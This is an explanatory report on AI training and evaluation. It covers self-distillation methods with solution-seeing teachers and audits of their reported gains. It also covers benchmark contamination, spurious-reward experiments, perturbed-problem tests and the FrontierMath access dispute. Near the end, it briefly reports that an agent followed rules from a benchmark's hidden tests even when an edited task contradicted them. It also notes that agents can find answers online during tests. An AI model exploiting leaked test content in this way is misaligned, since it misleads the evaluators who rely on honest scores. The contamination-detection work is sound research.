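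Now suppose the attempt has reached "The sum is" without finding the bases. The teacher puts nearly all its probability on 70, which is in its prompt. The student cannot work out 70 from what it has been given, so it can lower the loss only by memorising the number for this problem or by guessing. If many different solutions could follow the same kind of opening, the student minimises the loss by predicting the average of the different teachers' outputs. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026) reports that Zhu and colleagues attributed the method's failures in mathematics to this averaging.

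*From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) gives three reasons for the method's popularity. It provides a signal at every token, it needs no stronger teacher, and it corrects the student on text the student itself produces. GRPO, the training method behind DeepSeek-R1, needs no teacher either, but it gives only one score per attempt.

### The reported gains

Zhao and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models and tested them on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025. The table gives average accuracy over the three contests. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training.

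| Model size | Before training | GRPO, best checkpoint | OPSD, after 100 steps | OPSD, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 37.1% | 37.7% | 42.5% | 43.4% |
| 4 billion | 61.2% | 62.7% | 61.4% | 63.6% |
| 8 billion | 61.8% | 64.0% | 63.4% | 64.8% |

OPSD used much less compute than GRPO because it generated one attempt per problem, cut off at 1,024 tokens, while GRPO generated eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens. The gains in accuracy are less impressive, except for the smallest model. Choosing the best checkpoint by its test score inflates any method's results, and after a fixed 100 steps the four-billion-parameter model had gained only 0.2 points.

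Qwen3 models have a thinking mode, in which they write a long exploratory chain of thought before responding. With thinking off, they respond directly, though the response may still include some steps. Zhao and colleagues turned thinking off for the student and on for the teacher because this combination gave the strongest signal on mathematical words and the best results. Their teacher therefore had two advantages over the student, the solution and the thinking mode, and the second matters a great deal for the later audits.

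Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, used the same idea without expert solutions. In their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), the model attempts each problem several times. The teacher's prompt then contains one of the model's own successful attempts, if there is one, and any error messages from a failed attempt. In one example, a user asks for a program that lists the numbers from 1 to n, the model's program includes n, and the feedback is that it should not. With this feedback in its prompt, the teacher assigns a lower probability to the part of the program that includes n.

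SDPO scores each possible next token by log(p_T/p_S). In the invented example above, "divisor" would score ln(0.9/0.5) = +0.59 and "multiple" ln(0.1/0.5) = −1.61. The basic loss is the reverse KL divergence, from the student to the teacher, and the teacher changes slowly along with the student. On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming contest problems, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%, while GRPO raised it to 41.2%. On science questions and tool use, two models averaged 70.2% with SDPO and 66.6% with GRPO, and SDPO's responses were less than a third as long as GRPO's.

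### Following the solution through four stages

A higher score after training doesn't show that the student learned anything from the solution. Qiu and Agarwal divided the path from solution to student into four stages: Source (whether the teacher can use the solution), Encoding (whether the teacher's probabilities become better guidance), Transmission (whether the student learns from them) and Expression (whether the student applies what it learned when working alone). They tested the same three sizes of Qwen3.

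The first stage used only the hardest-level MATH problems that a model had failed in all 12 attempts. The model then made four new attempts at each problem with three different prompts, and two other models judged the solutions.

| Model size | Hard problems | No solution shown | Another problem's solution | This problem's solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 111 | 2.9% | 1.1% | 40.5% |
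| 4 billion | 44 | 1.1% | 1.7% | 64.2% |
| 8 billion | 35 | 0.0% | 1.4% | 58.6% |

Seeing the solution can improve the teacher's responses, but often because the teacher repeats it. GPT-5.6-Sol compared responses written with and without the solution, without being told which was which, and confirmed 105 improvements across the three model sizes. Only 48 of these (45.7%) were self-contained, meaning that they justified their reasoning without relying on unexplained steps from the solution, and 35 closely reproduced the solution. On problems from OpenThoughts, the collection used for training, 35 of 40 confirmed improvements were self-contained. Copying may therefore be most common on problems that the model can't solve by itself, where a developer most wants a teacher's help.

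The solution also helped the teacher recover from a student's errors. Qiu and Agarwal cut off 50 student attempts per model size just after a mathematical error and had the teacher continue them. The eight-billion-parameter teacher recovered 88.5% of the time with the solution in its prompt and 63.0% without it. But when asked whether an unfinished attempt was correct so far, the same teacher flagged only 16.5% of the attempts that contained an error when it had the solution, compared with 18.5% when it didn't. The other two models, with the solution, flagged 13.0% and 25.5%. A teacher can therefore recover from an error by following the solution, without being able to tell where the error is.

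In OPSD the teacher never gives such a verdict, so its probabilities might still contain useful information about errors. The second stage tested this. Adding the solution always widened the gap between teacher and student, but in most settings the gap was about as large on correct attempts as on incorrect ones. Qiu and Agarwal also stopped attempts just before an error, had the student write four short continuations, and used the teacher's probabilities to choose one. For the smallest model, the chosen continuations led to a correct solution 63.1% of the time, compared with 57.4% when the choice was based on the student's own probabilities. For the two larger models, the difference was about a percentage point in either direction, which is within the noise.

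The researchers acknowledge that an average over 512 tokens could hide a few well-placed corrections. A separate test suggests that such corrections exist but are hard to identify. At 135 places where the teacher and student preferred different next tokens, always choosing the one that turned out better would have raised the success rate by about 11 points, but a program trained to predict the better token did no better than chance.

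In the last stage, a small pilot, the teacher saw the solution and an instruction on how to repair a specific error, then wrote corrections to failed attempts. The researchers trained students on the corrections that a checker accepted. The students became better at predicting corrections on problems they hadn't seen, but they did worse than students of ordinary OPSD when they had to continue a flawed attempt themselves. The pilot had only 25 held-out problems for one model size and 20 for the other, and the models already solved about nine in ten of them before this training, so there was little room to improve.

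### A teacher without the solution

For the Transmission stage, Qiu and Agarwal trained students with a teacher that did not see the solution. With thinking on for the teacher and off for the student, the student could still learn from this teacher. If both had the same thinking mode, their prompts and parameters would be identical at the start, so the loss would be zero and the student would not change. Comparing these students with those whose teacher saw the solution shows the effect of the solution.

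The following scores are averages over five AIME and HMMT contests from 2024 to 2026, after 100 training steps, with the student's thinking off.

| Model size | Before training | Teacher with the solution | Teacher without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 8.7% | 8.5% | 9.9% |
| 4 billion | 16.1% | 28.7% | 43.9% |
| 8 billion | 18.4% | 36.1% | 44.7% |

The larger students improved a lot, and they improved more when the teacher had not seen the solution. Anyone who looked only at the 18-point gain from the teacher with the solution would probably credit the solution. But the untrained eight-billion-parameter model scored 62.5% on the same contests with thinking on. When its student rose to 44.7%, it recovered part of an ability that the model already had and that a user could get by turning thinking on. Qiu and Agarwal call this reasoning arbitrage.

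Ordinary OPSD brought no lasting gain when the teacher, the student and the test all used the same thinking mode. With thinking on throughout, the eight-billion-parameter model fell from 62.5% to 59.2%. In *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work suggesting a likely reason, which is that a teacher with the solution in its prompt has little need for words such as "wait" and "perhaps". Training the student to imitate that teacher therefore discourages it from going back over its own mistakes.

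Adhinarta and colleagues ran a stricter version of the control, keeping the prompt's wording fixed and changing only what stood in the solution's place. In Qiu and Agarwal's main comparison, the teacher with the solution was also encouraged to explore and backtrack, while the teacher without it had the student's plain prompt. Adhinarta and colleagues also varied the teacher's thinking mode separately. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on three contests, again with the student's thinking off. The model scored 19.3% before training.

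| In the teacher's prompt | Teacher's thinking on | Teacher's thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| This problem's solution | 33.1% | 19.5% |
| No solution | 44.6% | 20.4% |
| Another problem's solution | 33.2% | 19.1% |

Turning on the teacher's thinking raised the score by about 14 to 24 points. Replacing the right solution with an irrelevant one made almost no difference. The students' responses are also consistent with the gain coming from the teacher's thinking rather than from the solution. In up to 69.9% of responses, students with a thinking teacher reasoned at length in the first person and then printed the marker that closes a thinking block, although their thinking was off and no block was open. Ordinary fine-tuning on the data set's solutions raised the thinking-off score to 50.0%, higher than any version of OPSD.

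The smallest model is a partial exception. When Qiu and Agarwal tested it with thinking on, students scored 41.6% if their teacher had the solution and 39.0% if it did not, and the first group was ahead at every checkpoint. In a similar test by Adhinarta and colleagues, students scored 41.8% with the right solution, 39.7% with none and 41.0% with another problem's solution. More than half of that small advantage may therefore come from having any worked solution in the prompt, even one for a different problem.

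Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, found that the method improved reasoning only under narrow conditions and otherwise made responses longer without benefit, lowered accuracy or caused a collapse. They attribute the teacher's signal to its reasoning mode and whole prompt, not just to the content of the solution. *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* calls such teachers "thinking switches" in its full title.

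### Hidden tests and new problems

The thinking mode can't explain SDPO's result in programming, where the teacher learns from feedback on the student's own attempts. Adhinarta and colleagues found a different flaw in that result. Hübotter and colleagues had trained on all 131 LiveCodeBench problems, using half of each problem's tests, and then measured accuracy on the same problems with the full set of tests. They described this openly, and programming contests also judge submissions with hidden tests. Hidden tests can catch a program that only passes the visible ones, but they don't measure whether the model has become better at solving problems it hasn't trained on.

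Adhinarta and colleagues split the problems in half, trained on one half and tested on both. The table shows the change in accuracy after 200 steps, in percentage points, averaged over four runs.

| Model | SDPO, training problems, same tests | SDPO, training problems, hidden tests | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +23.1 | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +22.5 | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
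| Olmo-3-7B | +18.3 | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

Most of SDPO's gain carried over to hidden tests, because a program that passes half of a problem's tests is usually correct. None of the gain carried over to new problems. Models trained with SDPO also wrote fewer distinct solutions to each training problem than models trained with GRPO, which suggests that the SDPO models had memorised particular programs.

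The original measurement also exaggerated GRPO's benefit. GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by about 25 points on the training problems, compared with 3.7 points on new ones. A comparison on training problems therefore mostly measures how quickly each method fits them, and SDPO was faster. SDPO was still ahead on those problems at step 80, roughly where the original comparison ended, but GRPO overtook it on both Qwen models by about step 160. On new problems, GRPO was already ahead at step 80.

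With only about 65 new problems, a half-point change is not meaningful. The difference between the two methods on Qwen3-8B is about four problems. The large drop for Olmo and the consistent direction across all three models are better evidence than any single figure.

Hübotter and colleagues had kept separate test questions for science and tool use, and SDPO's gains on those were real. Adhinarta and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on each of the five subjects in turn. Accuracy on new questions in the training subject rose from an average of 49.6% to 66.1% with SDPO and 67.0% with GRPO, and SDPO often improved faster. But after training on any one of the four sciences, SDPO lowered average accuracy on the other subjects by 7.1 to 16.6 points, while GRPO raised it slightly. A developer who tested only the training subject would miss this drop.

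Adhinarta and colleagues also compared each method's first update, g, with ∇J, the direction that would most increase reward on new problems. A small step of size η changes the reward by about η⟨∇J, g⟩, so it helps only if the two directions roughly agree. For the Qwen models, all 24 versions of OPSD pointed slightly away from ∇J. However, some of those versions later gained more than 20 points with thinking off, so the direction of the first update is evidently a poor predictor of where a long training run will end.

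### The case for privileged teachers

A teacher that sees the solution can still be useful, even though the audits show that particular methods use it poorly. Some of the best evidence also comes from Qiu and Agarwal, who tested a variant called Purified OPSD. It reduces the part of the signal that comes from the solution text alone and keeps the teacher's probabilities close to those of the untrained model. With thinking on for both teacher and student, Purified OPSD left the three Qwen models 0.7 to 1.9 points above their starting scores, while ordinary OPSD left them 1.9 to 3.6 points below. The gain can't come from the thinking mode, because a teacher without the solution would have produced no update.

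Privileged information can also contain more than an answer. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared 16 kinds of privileged information on three tests for agents. Observations from the environment, advice based on the student's mistakes and detailed example runs often helped, and training with the strongest kinds beat GRPO under matched conditions. The paper also warns against choosing privileged information by how much it raises the teacher's score, because a leaked answer can raise that score without teaching the student anything.

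Memorising a problem is not a drawback, either, when the only aim is to solve that problem. Hübotter and colleagues used SDPO on single, very hard programming problems, where it didn't matter whether the model improved on others. They updated the model after each failed attempt with the error messages it had produced, and found solutions with about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling needed.

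*Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (Mendes, Park and Ritter, 2026) directly addresses reasoning that relies on a leaked result. Its method, DAIL, is for problems that the model can't solve. The researchers collected 417 old AIME problems that Qwen2.5-7B had failed to solve in 32 attempts, along with solutions written by people. A copy of the model, the teacher, has the solution in its prompt and expands it by filling in steps that an expert would skip. For models that reason at length, the student proposes each token and the teacher replaces it only if it assigns it too low a probability, which preserves more of the student's own way of reasoning.

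The expanded derivations can still force a calculation to arrive at a known result. To discourage this, Mendes and colleagues use a third copy of the model, the negative reference, whose prompt contains only the key numbers and expressions from the solution. With these results and no argument to connect them, it tends to jump from one to the next. At each token, training minimises

D(student ‖ teacher) − γ · D(student ‖ negative reference),

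where γ is between 0 and 1. The first term draws the student towards the model with the full solution, and the second pushes it away from the model with only the results. If γ is 1, the loss reduces to the student's average of log(negative reference's probability / teacher's probability). The student then does best to prefer tokens that the full argument makes much more likely than the bare results do.

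In the AIME question about number bases, the negative reference might have 56, 21, 49 and 70 in its prompt. Suppose it gives stating 70 at once a probability of 0.6, and the teacher gives it 0.3 (these probabilities are also invented). The ratio is 2, which raises the loss. If the negative reference gives listing the divisors of 56 a probability of 0.1 and the teacher gives it 0.5, the ratio is 0.2, which lowers the loss. This loss depends on what the argument has established so far, so it can treat a justified 70 differently from an unjustified one, whereas a simple penalty on mentioning the answer would treat them alike.

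Students that simply imitated the derivations scored higher than DAIL's students on the training problems but lower on new ones, as expected if they had learned the shortcuts. Training on STaR's answer-conditioned chains left the model worse than before. DAIL raised the original model's pass@128, the chance that at least one of 128 attempts is correct, by up to 31%.

Pass@128 is a generous measure because guessing can raise it. On the AIME, which has a thousand possible answers, 128 random guesses would include the right one about 12% of the time, and on a four-option question they would almost always include it. A method that only made the model's wrong answers more varied could therefore raise pass@128 somewhat. DAIL also trains on a fixed set of derivations instead of the student's latest attempts, so its success doesn't show that the same contrast would fix OPSD.

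It is also unclear how far the negative results apply to larger models. The audits by Qiu and Agarwal and by Adhinarta and colleagues cover models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Hübotter and colleagues found that SDPO's advantage over GRPO grew with model size, and they attribute this to larger models being better at finding their own mistakes in hindsight. However, they measured the advantage on the training problems. On new problems, the 14-billion-parameter model lost less than the eight-billion-parameter one, though it still gained nothing. A much larger teacher might recognise the errors these teachers missed, but neither audit tested one.

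## Test answers in the training data, and tests on new problems

Developers deliberately put worked solutions in a teacher model's prompt, but test answers can also enter a model's training data by accident when they collect text from the web. Outside researchers can rarely search that data, so they look for signs of leaked answers in the model's output.

### Finishing a question from its opening

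One sign that a model saw a test question in training is that it can finish the question from the first few words. *Reasoning or Memorization?* tested this by cutting questions short and letting models continue them. It measured how often the continuation matched the rest of the question exactly (the partial-prompt completion rate) and how often it contained the right answer.

One prompt consisted only of the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B completed the question exactly as in the original, which concerns whether 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and correctly answered 7, although nothing in the prompt points to 2²⁴. Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, generated a different question, about divisors.

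With the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the questions and gave the right answer to 53.6%. Llama3.1-8B managed 3.8% and 2.4%. These are the completion rates on five tests:

| Test | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC (a US school contest) | 83 | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
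| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 100 | 0% | 0% |

The 2025 AIME and this version of LiveMathBench came out after the Qwen model, which could not complete any of their questions. The model correctly answered only 2.0% of the shortened LiveMathBench questions, compared with 1.0% for Llama. The contrast with the older tests is strong evidence that the Qwen model had learned from them.

The completion rate depends on how much of each question is in the prompt. Given the first 80%, Qwen completed 5 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems and Llama completed 3, presumably because the last few words of a question are often predictable. A rate of zero also doesn't rule out near-copies, such as those Balunovic and colleagues found for some of the same AIME questions.

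Completing a question also doesn't prove that the model remembers the answer, because it could solve the question after reconstructing it. Qwen's continuations often contained orderly solutions, which the researchers take as a sign of worked solutions in the training data, but a capable model would write orderly solutions anyway. Lan and colleagues' comparison of original and renumbered problems is better evidence of memorised answers, because it didn't let the model reason.

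### Writing out the rest of the test

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested whether base models, which continue a text and have not yet been trained as assistants, could reproduce test questions without being shown any part of them. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often wrote the next questions in the test, in order, with their answers. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model's text matched the full question, any answer options and the reference answer.

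By this measure, ERNIE reproduced 80.1% of the GSM8K word problems, in some cases with the worked solutions, and 34.6% of the main GPQA set. Three models from DeepSeek, Tencent and Xiaomi reproduced between 0.8% and 5.1% of GSM8K and none of GPQA. None of the four reproduced any of MATH-500, though the researchers note that a score of zero doesn't prove the training data were clean. The method probably works best when a model has learned a test as one continuous list.

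The researchers then recalculated the scores with every leaked question marked wrong. ERNIE's GSM8K score fell from 91.2% to 17.2%. Its average over 20 tests fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first to last among the four models.

The adjusted score greatly underestimates unaided accuracy, because a model may be able to solve a question that it has also memorised. ERNIE's adjusted score of 17.2% comes entirely from the 19.9% of questions that it had not reproduced, so it solved about 86% of those, compared with 92% of the leaked ones. If both groups are equally hard, the leak added about five points to the GSM8K score, rather than the 74 that the adjustment removes. The leak's effect could be larger, since ERNIE may have memorised questions that it didn't write out.

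A third method measures how a model's confidence changes when it is shown other examples from the same test. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) found that these examples usually make a model more confident on unfamiliar material but can make it less confident on material from its training data. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to Qwen3-4B, whose confidence fell on 45.9% of MATH problems and 28.2% of GSM8K problems. The figures for Pythia-1.4B, whose training data predate both tests, were 14.9% and 1.3%. The method therefore flags some problems that a model never trained on, so a score means little without a clean model for comparison.

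### Rephrased questions

Checks that use partial prompts and continuations detect only exact wording, so they can miss a rephrased copy of a test. In July 2026, a German consortium disclosed such a case in Soofi S, its open model for German and English. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* that the team had built a data set of rephrased questions from the training portions of 25 standard benchmarks. GPQA has only a test portion, but the website that hosts it labels that portion "train" by default, and the team's program selected data by label. Soofi S therefore trained on rephrased GPQA questions, in English and in machine-translated German.

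During the later stages of training, the model's score on GPQA Diamond rose from 32.3% to 43.4%, a gain of about 22 correct answers out of 198. The rise was gradual, and the score on a programming test rose even more (18.3 points), so the team noticed nothing unusual. People outside the project found the questions by reading the published data set. Few developers publish their training data, so the same mistake elsewhere could easily go unnoticed. Only a comparison with a model trained without the questions could show how many of the 11 points came from the leak.

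The team withdrew its GPQA scores and a group of other results that had included GPQA, and released a corrected data set. It now checks every source against a list based on the original publications, and searches the training data for runs of words that also appear in its tests. The list should prevent a repeat, but the word search probably wouldn't, because Arena, a site that compares language models, has shown that paraphrased or translated test items easily get past such searches.

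### Rewards that ignore the answer

Contamination can also mislead researchers about training methods. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning but replaced the usual reward for a correct answer with other rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points with random rewards, 13.8 with rewards for correct formatting alone, and 24.1 with rewards for matching an incorrect answer. The usual reward raised it by 29.1 points, according to the paper's conference version, so most of the gain seemed to require no information about the right answers. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

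This is puzzling because a coin toss rewards good and bad responses equally often. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that under random rewards, GRPO's scores for responses are spread symmetrically around zero, so the updates should cancel out on average.

Shao and colleagues attributed the gain to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far an update can move the probability of a token. *Reasoning or Memorization?* gives an example with a limit of 20% in each direction. A token with a probability of 0.85 would have to reach an impossible 1.02 before the upper limit applied, so only the lower limit has any effect, and the net push is upwards. A token with a probability of 0.5 can reach both of its limits, 0.4 and 0.6, and gets almost no net push. Random rewards could therefore strengthen whatever the model was already likely to write.

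Researchers disagree about what that was. Shao and colleagues pointed to Qwen models' useful habit of reasoning by writing Python code, even though nothing runs the code. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that the share of responses with such code rose from about 65% to over 90% under spurious rewards, and that accuracy rose along with it. On this view, training brought out an ability the model already had. Other researchers think it brought out memorised answers to MATH-500.

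### Random arithmetic

The two explanations make different predictions about problems that the model can't have memorised. If random rewards bring out real ability, they should help there too. The researchers behind *Reasoning or Memorization?* therefore wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems of 1 to 20 steps from random numbers, and called the collection RandomCalculation. One five-step problem is

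45² − (94/6) / ((76/4)/(19/5) − 35³) + 81²,

which comes to about 8586.000365. A model almost never gets every decimal right, so an all-or-nothing reward would teach it very little. Instead, a response a to a problem with reference answer b earned

r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In this example, an answer of 8586 earns almost 1, while 8600 earns about 0.5 because it is off by more than 1 but close in relative terms.

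The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems of a given length and tested it on 300 others. With correct rewards, it improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards or rewards for wrong answers, it stayed near its starting level or made small, unstable gains, which mostly disappeared when the problems had ten steps instead of five. When the researchers gave better answers lower rewards, performance collapsed.

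This result is evidence against the idea that a strong model improves under any reward. It is weaker evidence against the coding habit as an explanation, because long decimal arithmetic is very different from contest mathematics. Writing Python without running it may help a model organise an argument about divisors but not help it divide 15.67 by 42,870.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* avoids this problem by comparing MATH-500 with LiveMathBench, which also contains contest-style problems. Accuracy on LiveMathBench rose only slightly under spurious rewards, and it rose on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. This suggests that the training has a small general benefit, such as better-organised solutions, and that memory has a larger effect on MATH-500. Qwen3-8B showed the same signs of contamination as the older Qwen model.

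### Gains that memory can't explain

In later experiments, random rewards also helped in some cases where no answer had leaked. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, took versions of the seven-billion-parameter model OLMo-2 saved at different points in its original training, trained them further and tested them on synthetic word problems. In one experiment, two of these versions learned from the same responses with the same random rewards. The earlier version began at 2.5% and never finished above 14.0%. The later one began at 13.5%, and its best run finished at 80.0%.

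Another experiment replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Accuracy rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When random tokens replaced the instruction too, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. A model can't learn answers from meaningless questions, so the gain must have come from something the model could already do.

These are the best runs, however, and random rewards usually did not produce such large gains. The later version of OLMo-2 gained an average of only 4.5 points across the 16 runs that included the 80.0% result, and 13.7 points across another set of runs.

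Chen and colleagues also reject contamination as a full explanation, because they found gains in Llama models and in QwQ, another model from Alibaba. They calculate that the effect of clipping is too small to matter, and suggest that random rewards harm stronger models less because those models write fewer wrong responses that could be rewarded. But they tested mainly on MATH-500, so it's hard to tell how far memorized answers explain their results for Alibaba's models. Mao and colleagues trained their two versions of OLMo-2 on identical responses, so the number of wrong responses can't explain why one gained more than the other.

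*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, calls the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping rules. It also reports that the original gains mostly disappeared on the 2025 AIME. Memorization probably explains much of Qwen's gains on MATH-500, but not every gain from random rewards.

### Training claims in doubt

Many other papers from 2025 reported that Qwen2.5 models improved on the same older tests with little or no supervision. *Reasoning or Memorization?* lists methods that train on a single example or on problems without reference answers, reward confident or self-consistent answers, or continue training during the test. Their gains seldom carried over to Llama or OLMo. The methods may still work, but the reported scores don't show whether the models got better at reasoning or at recall.

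The starting scores are also a problem. Qwen's base models do much worse on MATH-500 when the question comes in the standard chat format, and the researchers found that much of the apparent gain from training only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to its score without that format. Spurious Rewards reports that putting meaningless placeholder text in the prompt, without any training, raised the model's score by 19.4% compared with the default prompt, nearly as much as training with random rewards did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who rechecked the starting scores in several such papers, argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model given a few solved examples in its prompt.

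Test answers in the training data are less of a problem for experiments that compare two students trained from the same model, such as Lee and colleagues' study of answer-conditioned chains. Both students start with the same memorized answers, although training could still bring these out to different degrees.

### Changing the problem

A tester can also alter an old problem so that the memorised answer is wrong. In the AIME question about number bases, the tester could ask for the sum of the bases in which 18 divides 98. The method is the same, but b + 8 must now divide 64. The bases are therefore 24 and 56, and the answer is 80, but a model that recalls the original answer will write 70.

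Small changes to the text can also make a problem harder. If the tester instead changes 97 to 907, b + 7 must divide 448. Seven bases are then valid, and they add up to 915. A model might score lower on this version only because the problem takes more work.

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, made a simple and a hard version of each of 279 of the hardest problems in MATH. The original method solves only the simple versions.

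| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 58.8% | 51.6% | 27.2% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

All 18 models did much worse on the hard versions, but Huang and colleagues acknowledge that these are simply more difficult. The simple versions are better evidence of memorisation, especially because some of the originals came from MATH's training set and others from its test set. MetaMath's score fell from 32.3% on the original training problems to 7.3% on their simple versions, but rose from 5.2% to 7.8% on the test problems. It had evidently memorised the training problems. The score of the strongest model, o1-mini, did not drop on the simple versions.

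In *Benchmarking LLMs' Mathematical Reasoning with Unseen Random Variables Questions*, Hong, Wu and colleagues used programs to put random numbers into 115 MATH problems. DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 100% on the originals to 92.5% on the new versions, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct's fell from 87.8% to 72.7%. The researchers controlled the difficulty by hand and found no significant increase in calculation errors. Still, contest writers choose convenient numbers, and random replacements may not be as convenient. For example, one original has a right triangle with legs of 10 and 24, so the hypotenuse is exactly 26. A new version has legs of 16 and 10, so the hypotenuse is √356 and the answer needs rounding.

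R1's accuracy also fell by 7.8 points on problems adapted from the programming site LeetCode, about as much as on MATH. Hong and colleagues had rewritten these as mathematics problems and thought models were unlikely to have been trained on them in that form. The drop alone can't show whether R1 had memorized the site's original examples or the new numbers made the problems harder.

A wrong-answer control is more informative because it checks whether a model's wrong answer to an altered problem is the answer to the original. One MATH problem asks for the probability that three people chosen at random from a round table of ten sit next to each other, which is 1/12. In the altered version, the three are chosen in order and the second must sit between the other two, which lowers the probability to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed half of 20 attempts, and Huang and colleagues attributed 30% of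 the failures to the model treating the new problem as the old one. Those failures may reflect a memorized method more than a memorized answer.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a clearer case from programming. Schaeffer and Räuker found that in 23.3% of its attempts, the agent Kimi K3.1 stated rules that were in a benchmark's hidden tests but not in the agent's instructions. Its predecessor never did this. When an edited task contradicted one of these rules, Kimi K3.1 kept following the old rule.

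### New examinations

Researchers can avoid altering problems by using an unpublished examination. They often compare a model's scores on problems from before and after its training cutoff. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026) note in *Test of Time* that many have read a drop in scores on the later problems as a sign of contamination. But the later problems may also be harder or cover different topics. A drop is better evidence of contamination when a comparable model without the suspected contamination does equally well on both sets.

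A high score on a new examination is easier to interpret. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam*, Pyeon, Heo and colleagues (2025) tested 24 models on all 46 mathematics questions from South Korea's university entrance examination of 13 November 2025. The question writers work for about 40 days beforehand without phones or other outside contact, and the researchers transcribed the questions within two hours of their release.

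Models in the GPT-5 family scored 100 out of 100 in some combinations of language and question format. Grok 4, Qwen3 235B and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 97, and the small open model gpt-oss-20B scored 95.7. Using each model's best combination is a little generous, and 33 of the questions are multiple choice. The training data surely contained similar problems from earlier years, but no model could have memorised the answer key. GPT-5's score also rose from 82.6 to 100 as the researchers let it reason for longer, which would be odd if it were recalling answers.

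Olympiad problems are harder and require proofs, and the International Mathematical Olympiad sets new ones every year. In December 2025, Chen and colleagues cited work by Huang and Yang as evidence that models had reached a competitive, human level at that contest.

The contamination results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B therefore do not show a limit on what current models can do. That seven-billion-parameter model from 2024 had memorised much of MATH-500, but much stronger models did very well on new examinations a year later. Old tests also no longer distinguish between the best models. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page shows a top score of 95.45% on 1 September 2026, and the company has stopped running the test on new models.

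### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

Private problems can stay useful for longer than a published examination, provided model developers don't have the answers. FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a mostly private collection of problems that typically take a specialist several hours each. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a record score on it for its model o3.

Soon afterwards, a contractor reported in the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that Epoch AI had not actively told the mathematicians who wrote the problems about the funding. The mathematicians had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch AI had told them not to email about the problems. The contractor believed most of them expected the questions and answers to stay fully private.

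Epoch AI confirmed in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and solutions, apart from a holdout set. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, and received it shortly before the o3 announcement, but did not explain the ownership and access until the criticism in 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu as admitting, "We should have pushed harder for the ability to be transparent".

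Epoch AI also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. None of this is evidence that OpenAI broke that agreement. But outsiders cannot easily check a verbal promise, and a developer can benefit from having a test without training on it, for example by using it to choose between versions of a model.

The holdout set offers a partial check. It was to contain 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions, so Epoch AI could compare a model's score on these with its score on the rest. Epoch AI was still finalising the set when it published its clarification, after the o3 announcement. If a model solves 25% of the 50 problems, the 95% margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way, so a moderate advantage on the other problems could go undetected.

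According to Epoch AI, OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark. The benchmark now has 338 problems, after a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of them.

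## Answers that agents find during the test

A new or private test keeps its answers out of a model's training data. But most tests eventually become public, and an agent that can search the web may then find the answers during the test. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the US government, points out that this can happen even when the test is newer than the model.

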